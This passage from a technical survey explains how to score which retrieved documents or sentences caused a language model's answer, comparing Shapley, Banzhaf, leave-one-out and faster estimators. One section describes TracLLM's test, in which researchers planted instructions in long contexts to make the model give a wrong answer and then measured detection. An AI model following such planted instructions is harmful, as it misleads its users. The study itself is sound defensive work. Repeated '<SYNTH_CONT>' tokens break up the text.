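Nematov and colleagues describe the axiom correctly elsewhere in their paper, as a property of combined games. Their measurements do not depend on the mistake, but one of their explanations does. Two of the methods they test fit a linear model to sampled subsets, and they attribute the good results partly to the linear models upholding additivity. A linear model does treat documents as additive, but this simplifies the utility, and exact Shapley values satisfy the axiom without that simplification.

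### When the same documents give different utilities

The formula requires v(S) to be a single number that depends only on which documents are in S. A RAG system can violate this requirement.

Random text generation is one reason Shapley scores can fail the efficiency property. Storing one value per subset of documents restores it, but Naudot and colleagues warn that stored values can make the model look more consistent than it is in use.

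Grading can also vary between runs. Jiang and colleagues had a model judge 206 scoring criteria three times each, with the sampling temperature set to zero. When all the agents' contributions were present, the three runs disagreed on 5% of the criteria. For 22% of the criteria, they disagreed on at least one subset of the contributions. This matters more for Shapley values than for a single evaluation, because the Shapley calculation uses every subset. Jiang and colleagues excluded the disputed criteria from their main comparison, which is reasonable for testing a method, but someone who has to score a particular answer can't do that.

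The order of the documents in the prompt is harder to deal with, because the same set in a different order can give a different utility. Jiang and colleagues list the absence of order effects among the conditions under which their measure equals the classical Shapley value. The simplest remedy is to keep the retrieved order in every subset. Each subset then has only one prompt, so v is an ordinary function of the set and the axioms hold. But the scores then partly measure position. Two identical texts in first and fifth place may get different scores, which would not violate symmetry, because the texts are not interchangeable if the model treats the two places differently.

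One can remove the effect of position by defining v(S) as an average over document orders. Five documents have 120 orders, so in practice one averages a few random ones, which adds some noise.

### How many subsets there are

Every document is either in a subset or out of it, so n documents have 2ⁿ subsets.

| Documents | Measurements for leave-one-out | Measurements for exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
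| 5 | 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |

These figures assume that the software stores and reuses each result. Measuring both sides of every difference anew takes n × 2ⁿ measurements, or 10,240 for ten documents. At half a second per measurement, the calculation with stored results takes about nine minutes for ten documents and six days for twenty.

Exact values are therefore practical for a system that puts about five documents in the prompt, and for offline tests with about ten. Nematov and colleagues used ten documents for each of 200 questions, which took 204,800 measurements per model. Twenty documents are too many for routine use. Exact scoring of individual sentences is infeasible, because even a context of 32 sentences has more than four billion subsets. Beyond about ten units, one has to estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

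Grouping documents also reduces the number of subsets. If each publisher's pages are always included or excluded together, twenty pages from six publishers have only 64 subsets. Each publisher then gets an exact score, which may not equal the sum of its pages' individual scores.

Naudot and colleagues propose a compromise between the two formulas: they slide a window along the list of inputs, compute Shapley values inside the window while keeping everything outside it in the prompt, and average the results. For ten documents and a window of three, the method evaluates 36 different subsets. In their test on lists of four to ten symptoms, its agreement with the Shapley values fluctuated less than leave-one-out's. However, the method satisfies neither efficiency nor symmetry, and duplicates in first and eighth place would still both score zero because they never share a window.

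### Which score to use

Suppose documents A and B both state a fact worth 1, and document C states a separate fact worth 0.4. The leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 0.4, and the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4.

Leave-one-out is the right score for choosing one document to drop from the prompt. It shows that removing A or B alone would not lower the utility and that removing C would lower it most, whereas the Shapley values rank C last. Leave-one-out also measures the prompt that the system uses, while most of the Shapley value comes from smaller sets of documents that users may never encounter.

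The Shapley value is better than leave-one-out for finding the documents behind an answer. An engineer tracing a false statement that appears in both A and B needs to see both, but leave-one-out would point to C. The Shapley value is also the natural choice for dividing a payment, since the shares add up to the total. With leave-one-out, two publishers who supplied the same fact would get nothing for it. A weakness of Shapley shares is that a publisher with two of three identical pages would collect two thirds of the credit.

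Neither score gives the effect of removing several documents at once. A and B each have a leave-one-out score of zero, but removing both lowers the utility by 1. The Shapley values of A and C add up to 0.9, but removing both lowers the utility by only 0.4. Measuring the utility without those documents gives the exact effect and takes one more model call.

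## Estimating scores from a sample of document subsets

Ten documents of 500 tokens each form 1,024 subsets, which contain five documents on average. Measuring the utility of every subset takes about 2.56 million input tokens, plus the question and answer in each call. Measuring 64 random subsets takes about 160,000. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2024), one effort to reduce this computation, cut the time for Shapley-style explanations of long inputs from hours to minutes for single tokens, and to seconds for whole documents.

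Most estimators reduce computation by measuring only a sample of the subsets. They differ in which subsets they measure and how they turn the results into scores. Some would not produce Shapley values even with unlimited measurements.

### Adding documents in random orders

One can estimate the Shapley value by averaging over a few random orders of the documents instead of all of them. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, developed an algorithm of this kind, Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley, to value the examples in a training set. For retrieved documents, it works like this:

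1. Measure v(∅) and v(D).
2. Put the documents in a random order.
3. Starting from the empty set, add them one at a time in that order. Measure the utility after each addition and credit the change to the document just added.
4. Once the utility is within a chosen tolerance of v(D), stop measuring and give the remaining documents zero credit for this order.
5. Repeat from step 2 with new orders, and average each document's credits.

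Without step 4, the estimates are unbiased and converge to the exact Shapley values. The marginal contributions in each complete order sum to exactly v(D) − v(∅), so the scores have the right total after a single order, even if the individual scores are inaccurate.

Adding ten documents one at a time takes nine new measurements per order, because all orders share the empty set and the full set. A budget of 100 measurements therefore covers only about ten orders. If two documents are redundant, each gets a credit of 1 or 0 in each order, and its average over ten orders has a standard error of about 0.16, which is large for a score whose true value is 0.5.

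*Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) gives a number of orders m that is sure to be enough:

m ≥ r² log(2/δ) / 2ε²

Here r is the range of a document's possible contributions, ε is the largest acceptable error, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. If contributions lie between 0 and 1, keeping one document's error below 0.1 with 95% probability takes 185 orders, or 1,667 measurements, which is more than the 1,024 needed for exact values. The formula covers the worst case, but the redundant pair still needs about 96 orders.

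Stopping early helps most when a few documents supply the whole answer. If one document out of ten does so, an order takes 5.4 measurements on average instead of nine. Ghorbani and Zou justified the shortcut by noting that each new example matters less as a training set grows, and they set the tolerance based on the noise in their performance measure. Retrieved documents may not follow this pattern. If one of the remaining documents misleads the model and another corrects it, the algorithm skips two large contributions that cancel. The tolerance should therefore be a small fraction of v(D) − v(∅).

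### Changing the weight of each subset size

The Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) uses two parameters, α and β, to vary the weight with size. It does not satisfy the efficiency axiom, so the scores no longer add up to v(D) − v(∅). Rules that satisfy the other three axioms are called semivalues, and they include leave-one-out and the Shapley value.

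Beta Shapley estimates each document's score in four steps:

1. Draw a subset size from 0 to n − 1, with every size equally likely.
2. Draw a random subset of that size from the other documents.
3. Measure the utility of this subset with and without the document being scored.
4. Multiply the difference by the weight for that size, and average the results over many draws.

Each pair of measurements is used to score only one document, so 100 measurements give about five differences for each of ten documents. Nematov and colleagues say the method draws subset sizes from a beta distribution, but Kwon and Zou draw them uniformly and apply the weights afterwards.

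The scores converge to the Shapley value only when α and β are both 1. With other settings, they converge to a different quantity. An equivalent procedure is to draw a probability t from a beta distribution, include each of the other documents with probability t, and record what the scored document adds. With Beta(1,1), all values of t are equally likely, which gives the Shapley value. With Beta(16,1), t averages only 1/17, so most of the weight falls on very small subsets. For ten documents, 64% of the weight falls on adding the document to an empty prompt.

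That setting did well at finding mislabeled examples in training data, the problem Kwon and Zou were working on. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.458 over 15 datasets, against 0.411 for the Shapley value and 0.178 for leave-one-out. They attribute this to noise, which hides the small effect of adding one more example to a large training set.

This reasoning doesn't carry over to ten retrieved documents, because synergy appears in large subsets and log-likelihood has little noise. Beta(16,1) would give two redundant documents 0.94 each and two synergistic documents 0.06 each, whereas the Shapley value gives 0.5 in both cases. The document naming Suvsambil's capital would score near zero. A comparison with exact Shapley values, like the one Nematov and colleagues ran, also penalizes any setting except Beta(1,1) for differing from values it was not designed to estimate.

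### Fitting a weighted linear model

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates all the scores together by fitting a surrogate model. The surrogate predicts the utility of a subset by adding a baseline and one weight for each document present. The procedure is:

1. Measure v(∅) and v(D). Set the baseline to v(∅) and require the document weights to add up to v(D) − v(∅).
2. Sample other subsets and measure their utilities.
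3. Find the document weights that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors, multiplying the squared error for each subset of size s by

(n − 1) / (C(n, s) · s · (n − s))

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. For ten documents, this multiplier is 0.1 for a single document or a set of nine, and about 0.0014 for a set of five. The difference is so large partly because there are 252 sets of five and only ten single documents. But the single documents also have more weight in total, 1 against 0.36.

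With these multipliers and every subset measured, the document weights are exactly the Shapley values. The Savrak example from the previous section shows this. In that example, the model needs document 1 and either document 2 or document 3. With three documents, every subset in the fit has the same multiplier, 1/3, so it can be ignored. Documents 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so both have the same weight b, and document 1 has weight 1 − 2b because the weights must add up to 1.

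| Documents present | Utility | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 2b | (1 − 2b)² |
| 2 | 0 | b | b² |
| 3 | 0 | b | b² |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 − b | b² |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 − b | b² |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 2b | 4b² |

The errors add up to 1 − 4b + 12b², which is smallest at b = 1/6. Document 1 then gets 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each, which matches the exact calculation. But the surrogate predicts a utility of 0.67 for document 1 alone, when the true value is 0. A linear surrogate can therefore yield correct Shapley values without describing the utility well.

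The multipliers are correct only if every subset is equally likely to be sampled. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* gives the general rule, which is to divide each subset's multiplier by the probability of sampling that subset. If the software already samples subsets in proportion to their multipliers, it must weight the sampled subsets equally in the regression, or it will apply the multipliers twice.

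Sampling in proportion to the multipliers also wastes draws on repeats. For ten documents, 39% of draws would be single documents or sets of nine, and there are only 20 such subsets. It is better to measure each of the 20 once and use the remaining measurements for subsets of other sizes. The sets of nine also provide the leave-one-out scores without extra measurements, for comparison with the Shapley estimates.

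Another improvement is to measure subsets in complementary pairs. If one subset contains documents 1, 4 and 7, the next contains the other seven, so each document appears in exactly half of the sampled subsets. Randl and colleagues found that this gave the most repeatable Kernel SHAP scores among the variants they tested.

### ContextCite and the Banzhaf value

ContextCite also fits a linear surrogate, but it samples and weights the subsets differently. For documents, the steps are:

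1. Keep or remove each document with probability 1/2, independently of the others.
2. Measure the probability of the target answer and convert it to a logit.
3. Repeat with new random subsets, usually between 32 and 256 in total.
4. Fit a linear model with LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty parameter is 0.01, and the fitted weights are the scores.

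The LASSO penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which suits long contexts where only a few sentences matter. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 ablations for a context of 98 sentences, two of which seemed responsible for most of the answer. Ordinary regression would need at least 99 measurements to determine 98 weights and a baseline. With LASSO, the number needed grows in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter.

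Without the penalty, this procedure converges to the Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s to measure voting power. A document's Banzhaf value is the average change in utility from adding it to a subset of the other documents, with every subset weighted equally. The Shapley value instead gives equal weight to every subset size.

The software tosses a separate coin for each document, so each document's inclusion is independent of the others'. The fitted weight of document i is therefore the average utility of the subsets with i minus the average utility of those without it. Each subset S without i pairs with S ∪ {i}, and all these pairs are equally likely. The difference between the two averages is thus the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all such S, which is the Banzhaf value.

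Suppose three documents all state the same fact, so the utility is 1 if any of them is present and 0 otherwise. The four subsets with document 1 all have a utility of 1. Of the four without it, three have a utility of 1 and the empty set has 0, for an average of 3/4. Document 1's Banzhaf value is therefore 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, and the other two documents have the same value. These values add up to 3/4, although the utility of all three documents together is 1. Each document's Shapley value is 1/3, and these do add up to 1.

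| Rule | Chance t of including each other document | Each of two redundant documents | Each of two synergistic documents | Each of three duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Always 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | Any value from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Banzhaf value | Always 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Beta(16,1) | Usually close to 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

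For two documents, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are always identical. The gap widens as the number of duplicates grows. With five duplicates, each gets a Banzhaf value of 1/16 and a Shapley value of 1/5. If a sixth document supplies a separate fact worth 0.1, it ranks above the duplicates by Banzhaf value but below them by Shapley value. Banzhaf scores are therefore a poor basis for dividing payments when several publishers report the same fact.

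The Banzhaf value has a statistical advantage because every measurement contributes to every document's score. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), summarizing research on data valuation, says the Banzhaf value can also tolerate noisy utilities better, which could matter when an unstable grader supplies the utility. Efficiency is also less important if the scores are used only to rank items, as *Data Banzhaf* (2022) argues for detecting bad training data.

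The LASSO penalty moves ContextCite's scores slightly away from the Banzhaf values. In scikit-learn, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, a penalty of 0.01 on plain 0/1 inputs pulls each score toward zero by 0.04 when the sample is large, and sets smaller scores to zero. This hardly matters for logits, where one of their examples has scores above 20. It would matter for log-likelihood averaged over tokens. The 40-token answer discussed earlier, in which one document supplied the crucial fact, had a drop of only 0.07, and the same penalty would remove more than half of it. The penalty should therefore be chosen again when the utility changes.

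Cohen-Wang and colleagues also compared ContextCite with Kernel SHAP, using LASSO for both. Removing the sentences ContextCite ranked highest lowered the answer's probability more than removing those Kernel SHAP ranked highest, especially with few ablations. This supports using ContextCite to find influential sentences in long contexts, but it doesn't show which method comes closer to the Shapley value.

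### Choosing each subset from earlier results

All the methods so far can choose their subsets before they see any results. CAMAB, from Pan and colleagues, chooses each one in light of the previous measurements. It treats the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must learn which slot machines pay best while still playing them. It also assumes that the utility is roughly a baseline plus one weight for each document or sentence. The procedure is:

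1. Start with a normal distribution over each possible weight, with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Draw one random value for each weight from the current distribution.
3. Keep the documents whose drawn weights are positive, remove the rest, and measure the average log-likelihood of the target answer.
4. Update the distribution with the result, using Bayesian linear regression.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then use the means of the weights as scores.

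A document that has probably helped appears in most later subsets, while one with an uncertain effect appears in only some. Pan and colleagues report using up to 30% fewer model calls. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require information from several documents. The figures are the average drop in log-probability per token after removing the three highest-scored sentences, so larger is better.

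| Model calls | CAMAB | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.617 | 0.362 |
| 40 | 0.676 | 0.614 |
| 60 | 0.691 | 0.666 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.704 |

CAMAB did better with 40 calls than Kernel SHAP did with 60, but it barely improved beyond 40 calls, and Kernel SHAP overtook it at 100. The large gap at 20 calls is probably due to the number of sentences. HotpotQA contexts average 42 sentences in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' sample, so regression alone can't determine the weights from 20 measurements. CAMAB's starting distribution supplies the missing information. With ten whole documents, 20 measurements outnumber the weights, so CAMAB may save fewer calls.

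It is also unclear what CAMAB's scores converge to. If the utility is additive, they converge to the same values as the other methods' scores. Otherwise, they depend on which subsets the algorithm happened to choose. For instance, once there is strong evidence that two redundant documents both help, the algorithm keeps both in nearly every round, and those rounds provide little information about how to divide the credit between them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the search can settle on a poor solution.

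They also argue that the method captures interactions between sentences through its precision matrix, which records how precisely each weight and combination of weights has been estimated. But the formula for updating this matrix uses only the subsets tried, not their utilities. The matrix can therefore reflect interactions only indirectly, through their effect on which subsets the method tries later.

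CAMAB must make its calls one after another because each choice depends on the previous result. In a timing test with 100 calls per question, CAMAB took 34 seconds and Kernel SHAP took 37. But Kernel SHAP and ContextCite could finish much sooner on a service that accepts many calls at once. CAMAB makes most sense for ranking many sentences when each call is expensive and speed is less important.

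### How many subsets to measure

Randl and colleagues use ten measurements per document, or all the subsets if there are fewer. For documents of 500 tokens, the rule gives these budgets:

| Documents | Possible subsets | Measurements under the rule | Approximate document tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 40,000 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 90,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | 250,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 200 | 1,000,000 |

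Doubling the number of documents from ten to twenty quadruples the number of tokens, because there are twice as many subsets to measure and each is twice as long. With six documents, the rule saves only four measurements, so one might as well compute the exact values.

The evidence for the rule is thin, because Randl and colleagues tested their sampling choices on questions with five documents, where the rule would measure every subset. Theory gives some support for a budget that grows a little faster than the number of documents. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* shows that Kernel SHAP's error becomes predictable once the number of measurements is on the order of n(log n)⁴, where n is the number of documents. This result leaves out the constant factor, so it can't show whether ten measurements per document are enough. The rule is a reasonable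 place to start, and repeated runs can show whether a particular answer needs more measurements.

For about ten documents, Kernel SHAP with complementary pairs is a good default. It estimates Shapley values and uses every measurement to inform all the scores. Nematov and colleagues found it the closest to exact values among the estimators they tested. For dozens of sentences, ContextCite is often more practical if Banzhaf values suit the purpose.

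Randl and colleagues draw 200 small samples from the subsets they have already measured, fit Kernel SHAP to each sample, and average each document's scores across the samples. This reduced the error in their five-document test without further model calls.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* introduces a more elaborate method, EASE. It uses part of the budget on a pilot sample to decide how often to sample each subset size. It then draws a new sample and fits a surrogate whose scores are easy to compute. Finally, it uses the new measurements to estimate and correct the errors in those scores. This works even if the surrogate is inaccurate, although a better one reduces the sampling error. In the paper's experiments, which covered several kinds of scores, EASE had lower errors than existing estimators. It is probably not worth using for ten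 documents, but it could be for larger sets.

### Checking that the scores are stable

The simplest way to check whether the scores are stable is to repeat the procedure with new random seeds, which select different subsets, and compare the results. Three to five runs are enough to reveal serious instability. If document 4 scores 0.30, 0.12 and 0.41 in three runs, its average of 0.28 doesn't reliably place it above a document that scores 0.25. The measurements from all the runs can then go into one final fit.

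Suppose the three duplicates are retrieved with seven irrelevant documents, and the software estimates each document's Banzhaf value as the average utility of subsets with it minus the average utility of subsets without it. With 64 random subsets, the standard error is about 0.08, both for a duplicate with a true score of 0.25 and for an irrelevant document with a true score of zero. With 256 subsets, it falls to about 0.04. Since halving the error takes four times as many subsets, it helps to decide first how small a difference between documents matters.

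Comparing scores across runs is better than comparing only rankings, because two duplicates with nearly equal scores may swap places from run to run even when both scores are accurate. If the utility depends on generated text, the text-generation seeds should also change between runs. Otherwise, the runs could agree because they reuse the same unrepresentative answers.

Agreement between runs measures only sampling error. ContextCite will give consistent scores with enough ablations, but they will still be close to Banzhaf values. The total of the scores is also a weak check. Kernel SHAP forces its scores to add up to v(D) − v(∅), and scores from complete random orders do so automatically, so the total is correct even when the individual scores are poor.

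Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend leaving a few ablations out of the fit and testing whether the surrogate can predict them. The summed scores of the documents in each held-out subset should rank the subsets in the same order as the measured utilities. If the ranking is poor and the scores also change between runs, more measurements should help. If the ranking is poor but the scores are stable, the likely cause is interaction between the documents, as in the Savrak example, which more sampling will not fix.

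## Cheaper leave-one-out scores for long contexts

Leave-one-out takes only n + 1 model calls for n passages, but each call processes almost the whole context, so the total number of tokens processed grows with the square of the number of passages. Scoring one answer requires processing about 4 million tokens with 200 passages of 100 tokens each, and about 16 million with 400 passages. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, timed the method on stories averaging 18,400 words, split into 100-word passages. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, leave-one-out took an average of 464 seconds per answer.

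### Caching, groups and smaller models

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways to avoid most of this work. The first is to store and reuse the keys and values, which are internal values the model computes for each token. They depend only on that token and the ones before it, so removing passage 120 leaves those for passages 1 to 119 unchanged. Reusing them saves half the computation on average, though leave-one-out ran only about 1.6 times faster in practice. The scores differed only by rounding errors.

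The second technique is to remove groups before single passages. AttriBoT first removes each paragraph in turn and keeps the few whose removal lowers the answer's log-likelihood most. It then builds a shorter prompt from those paragraphs and removes their sentences one at a time. The same procedure works for groups of passages. Suppose the 200 passages form 20 groups of ten, and the software keeps the top three groups. The first stage takes 20 removals, each leaving 190 passages for the model to process, and the second takes 30 removals, each leaving 29. The total is 4,670 passages, about 8.5 times fewer than the 39,800 needed to remove all 200 one at a time.

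This works if the effect of removing a group is close to the sum of its members' leave-one-out scores. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two for Llama-3.1-70B on HotpotQA. The correlation may be lower for a typical search result, because HotpotQA's paragraphs come from different Wikipedia articles and probably repeat one another less than ten web pages on the same news story would.

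The third technique computes the scores with a smaller model from the same family as the one that wrote the answer. The smaller model has to assign a probability to each token of the existing answer, and those probabilities have to fall when the removal of a passage would also lower the larger model's. It does not have to be able to answer the question itself. On HotpotQA, the sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, at about a ninth of the computation. A 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Most sentences score near zero, so these correlations mainly show that the models agree on the few sentences with large scores. Small models from a different family did somewhat worse.

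A more careful version uses the small model only to shortlist sentences, which the large model then scores. When the 8-billion-parameter model kept ten of about 41 sentences, the shortlist contained 85% of the sentences that stood out in the large model's own scores. The method missed the other 15% because the large model scored only the shortlist.

Together, these techniques made scoring more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out, and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. To measure the loss in accuracy, Liu and colleagues compared the rankings with the sentences that human annotators had marked as supporting each HotpotQA answer. Mean average precision, which is high when the marked sentences are near the top of the ranking, was 10% lower than for exact leave-one-out. The loss was larger when measured by agreement with the large model's own exact scores, which is the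 more important comparison for contributive attribution.

The AttriBoT paper also reports that AttriBoT matched leave-one-out scores as closely as ContextCite did, with a small fraction of the compute. This comparison is unfair to ContextCite, which estimates something close to Banzhaf values rather than leave-one-out scores.

They recommend always using caching, then adding grouping and shortlists that keep three to five paragraphs or sentences, and turning to smaller models only if that is still too slow. Only caching comes with a guarantee. The test contexts averaged only 38 to 50 units, so the savings for hundreds of passages are estimated from a calculation like the one above.

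### Searching by repeated halving

Wang and colleagues designed TracLLM to find text that an attacker has planted in a long context. It looks for the K passages that contributed most to the answer. With 200 passages and K = 5, it works like this:

1. Split the context in half repeatedly until there are more than K groups. Here, this gives eight groups of 25 passages.
2. Score each group's contribution to the target answer.
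3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and delete the rest from the prompt.
4. Split each remaining group in half and return to step 2. Stop when K single passages remain.

In this example, the search takes six rounds and scores at most 58 groups, and the prompt gets shorter each round. The score in step 2 can be the group's leave-one-out score, its Shapley value, or its utility on its own. By default, TracLLM runs a separate search with each of these three scores and gives every passage the highest score it received.

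It also changes the Shapley estimate by averaging only the largest 20% of a group's contributions over the random orders, instead of all of them. Suppose five passages state the same fact, worth 1. Each comes first, and so contributes 1, in about a fifth of the orders, which gives it a score of about 1 instead of 0.2. This makes duplicates easy to find, but the scores no longer add up to the total.

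In the main test, the researchers planted the same instruction at five random places in each document. The instruction told the model to give a particular wrong answer, and one copy was usually enough to produce that answer. Each method then picked five passages. The table shows the results for documents averaging about 11,200 words. Precision is the share of picked passages that contained planted text, and recall is the share of passages with planted text that the method picked.

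| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Shapley value, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| Shapley value, 20 random orders | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1,876 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |

TracLLM took twice as long as plain leave-one-out, but it produced results like those of the Shapley value in less than a quarter of the time needed to estimate Shapley values directly. The time saved grows with context length. For one context of 40,000 words, the Shapley estimate would have taken 18 times as long as TracLLM.

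The method in the table's last row, which gives the model one passage at a time and measures the probability of the answer, worked just as well as TracLLM and took four seconds. But it works only when one passage is enough to produce the answer. In another test, the attack consisted of two texts that had an effect only together, and the one-at-a-time method found 14% of the planted passages while TracLLM found 95%. TracLLM is worth the extra time when passages may depend on one another.

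Wang and colleagues also prove that, with Shapley values as the group scores and a large enough K, TracLLM finds every responsible passage in two idealised cases. The model must give the answer exactly when all the responsible passages are present, or exactly when at least one of them is. The Savrak example fits neither case because it combines the two conditions. The proof also does not cover searches that use leave-one-out scores.

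### Learning to predict the effect of removal

AttriBoT and TracLLM run new ablations for every answer. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) instead run many ablations once to train AT2, a predictor that needs no further ablations.

The predictor works from attention weights. A model has hundreds of attention heads, each with its own weights, and they do different jobs. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a football kicker's shortest field goal, one head put most of its attention on the three distances given in the text, while two others attended to unrelated words. Averaging all the heads mixes useful ones with useless ones, which may be why attention worked for one model and failed for another in the earlier ContextCite comparison. AT2 learns how far to rely on each head:

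score of passage i = Σₕ θₕ aᵢₕ

Here aᵢₕ is head h's attention to passage i while the model writes the answer, and θₕ is that head's learned weight, which is the same for every question.

Training AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 random ablations each took 64,000 model calls. Training chooses the weights so that the predicted effects of these ablations correlate with the measured ones. Once trained, AT2 scores a new answer in less than half the time of a single model call. It makes up for its training calls after about 2,000 answers if the alternative is a surrogate fitted to 32 ablations per answer, and after about 320 if the alternative is leave-one-out on 200 passages. Each model needs its own training, so AT2 makes little sense for a one-off investigation.

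In tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 did about as well as surrogates fitted to many ablations for each answer, even when it was trained on a general set of instructions rather than examples from the task being tested. However, its training ablations remove each token with probability 1/2, as ContextCite's do for sentences, so AT2 is trained to predict something closer to Banzhaf values than to leave-one-out scores.

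A newer method, *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026), does train on leave-one-out scores. It works with language models turned into classifiers, which the researchers call System One models. These models read a document and a question and return a probability for each of a fixed list of options, without writing any text. To make the training data, the researchers removed each unit of a document in turn and recorded how far the probability of the chosen option fell. They then fitted weights to the attention heads to predict these falls. Because the model writes no answer, Jevidence uses the attention from the last position in the prompt and a few positions before it.

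The training set had 44,747 questions and 379,405 document units, so making the data took about 424,000 calls for each model. In use, Jevidence adds 2–7% to the time of a decision, while leave-one-out takes 33 to 36 times as long as Jevidence. With about 37 units per document, as in the test set, Jevidence must replace leave-one-out for roughly 11,500 decisions to save as many calls as were used to make its training data. It takes fewer decisions to save as many tokens, because the training documents were much shorter.

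Unlike most work in this field, Cheng and colleagues designed Jevidence to find the evidence that bears on the question, whether or not it influenced the model, and they judge the results against human labels. Jevidence was trained on leave-one-out scores, but its top-ranked unit matched a human label more often than theirs did on 20 of 24 models. Some of the gain came from documents with duplicated evidence, plausibly because the head weights come mainly from documents in which removal had an effect, and the same heads then attend to both copies of a repeated fact.

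Another part of the gain came from questions the model answered without relying on the document. In those cases the supporting passage only corroborates the answer, so the results don't show that Jevidence is better than leave-one-out at finding what caused an answer.

Like other attention-based methods, both predictors need access to the model's internals. The choice of heads also affects accuracy. When Cheng and colleagues limited AT2 to the layers that can attend to the whole prompt, its top-ranked unit was correct 14 to 22 percentage points more often on Gemma-based models.

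### Estimating all the scores from random directions

The speed-ups so far were measured in experiments and could differ for a new model or dataset. In November 2026, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues published *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, which presents an algorithm with a proven limit on its error. Under one condition, the algorithm estimates every leave-one-out score using a number of evaluations that does not depend on the length of the context.

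The algorithm relies on partial removal, giving each token a number w between 0 (fully present) and 1 (fully removed). In every attention layer, it multiplies the token's attention weight by 1 − w, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. At w = 1, the model runs as if the token were missing, except that later tokens keep their positions. The same procedure works for a whole passage if all its tokens share one value of w.

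The utility is now a smooth function φ of n numbers, which means that one can expand it as a Taylor series around the full prompt. When only token i is removed, the series is

φ(eᵢ) = φ(0) + aᵢ + bᵢᵢ + cᵢᵢᵢ + …

where φ(0) is the utility of the full prompt and φ(eᵢ) is the utility without token i. The leave-one-out score is the difference between them. The coefficients aᵢ describe each token by itself, bᵢⱼ describes pairs of tokens, and cᵢⱼₖ describes triples. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, gives every aᵢ in one pass. The others are the difficulty, because 1,000 tokens have a million pair coefficients and a billion triple coefficients.

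The condition, called stability, is that the coefficients shrink quickly from one degree to the next. Take all the coefficients of degree r, square them, add them up and take the square root. For the guarantee to hold, the result must be no more than α/4ʳ at every degree, for some constant α. The algorithm then has five steps:

1. Compute φ(0) and every aᵢ exactly.
2. Draw a random complex number gⱼ for each token, and compute how the gradient changes as all the w values move in that direction. For the pair terms, this gives each token i the sum of bᵢⱼgⱼ over all j, up to a known factor.
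3. Multiply token i's result by the complex conjugate of gᵢ. The random numbers are independent, so the terms for other tokens average out to zero and only bᵢᵢ remains. A similar step isolates cᵢᵢᵢ and the higher terms.
4. Repeat with new random numbers, and average the results after discarding the highest and lowest.
5. Use the same results to estimate which tokens have the noisiest scores. Remove those tokens one at a time and measure the utility exactly.

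The stability condition removes the dependence on context length. The noise in a token's estimate comes from that token's pair and higher-order coefficients, and stability limits their combined size over all tokens. This caps the number of noisy tokens however long the prompt is, and step 5 deals with those tokens.

Liaw and colleagues prove that O(√log(1/ε) / ε) evaluations are enough to keep every error below a fixed multiple of ε, with a fixed probability such as 99%. Halving the error takes slightly more than twice as many evaluations. An earlier method that Sam Gunn developed for training data would, if adapted, take on the order of log(n)/ε² evaluations. Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for any algorithm whose only information about the model comes from the utility, its gradients and its derivatives along chosen directions. An algorithm that uses the model's internal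 structure might need fewer evaluations.

These bounds hide large constants. With the constants in the proof, ε = 1/16 and 99% confidence require about 19,500 evaluations. If a context has fewer units than that, the algorithm measures each removal, so the guarantee saves no evaluations for a few hundred passages. Far fewer evaluations may be enough in practice, but each one takes more work than an ordinary model call.

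The error limit is ε times α, and α can be large. If two duplicates A and B state a fact worth 1, the utility is 1 − w_A·w_B. The stability condition then requires α to be at least 11, so with ε = 1/16 the error limit is about 0.7.

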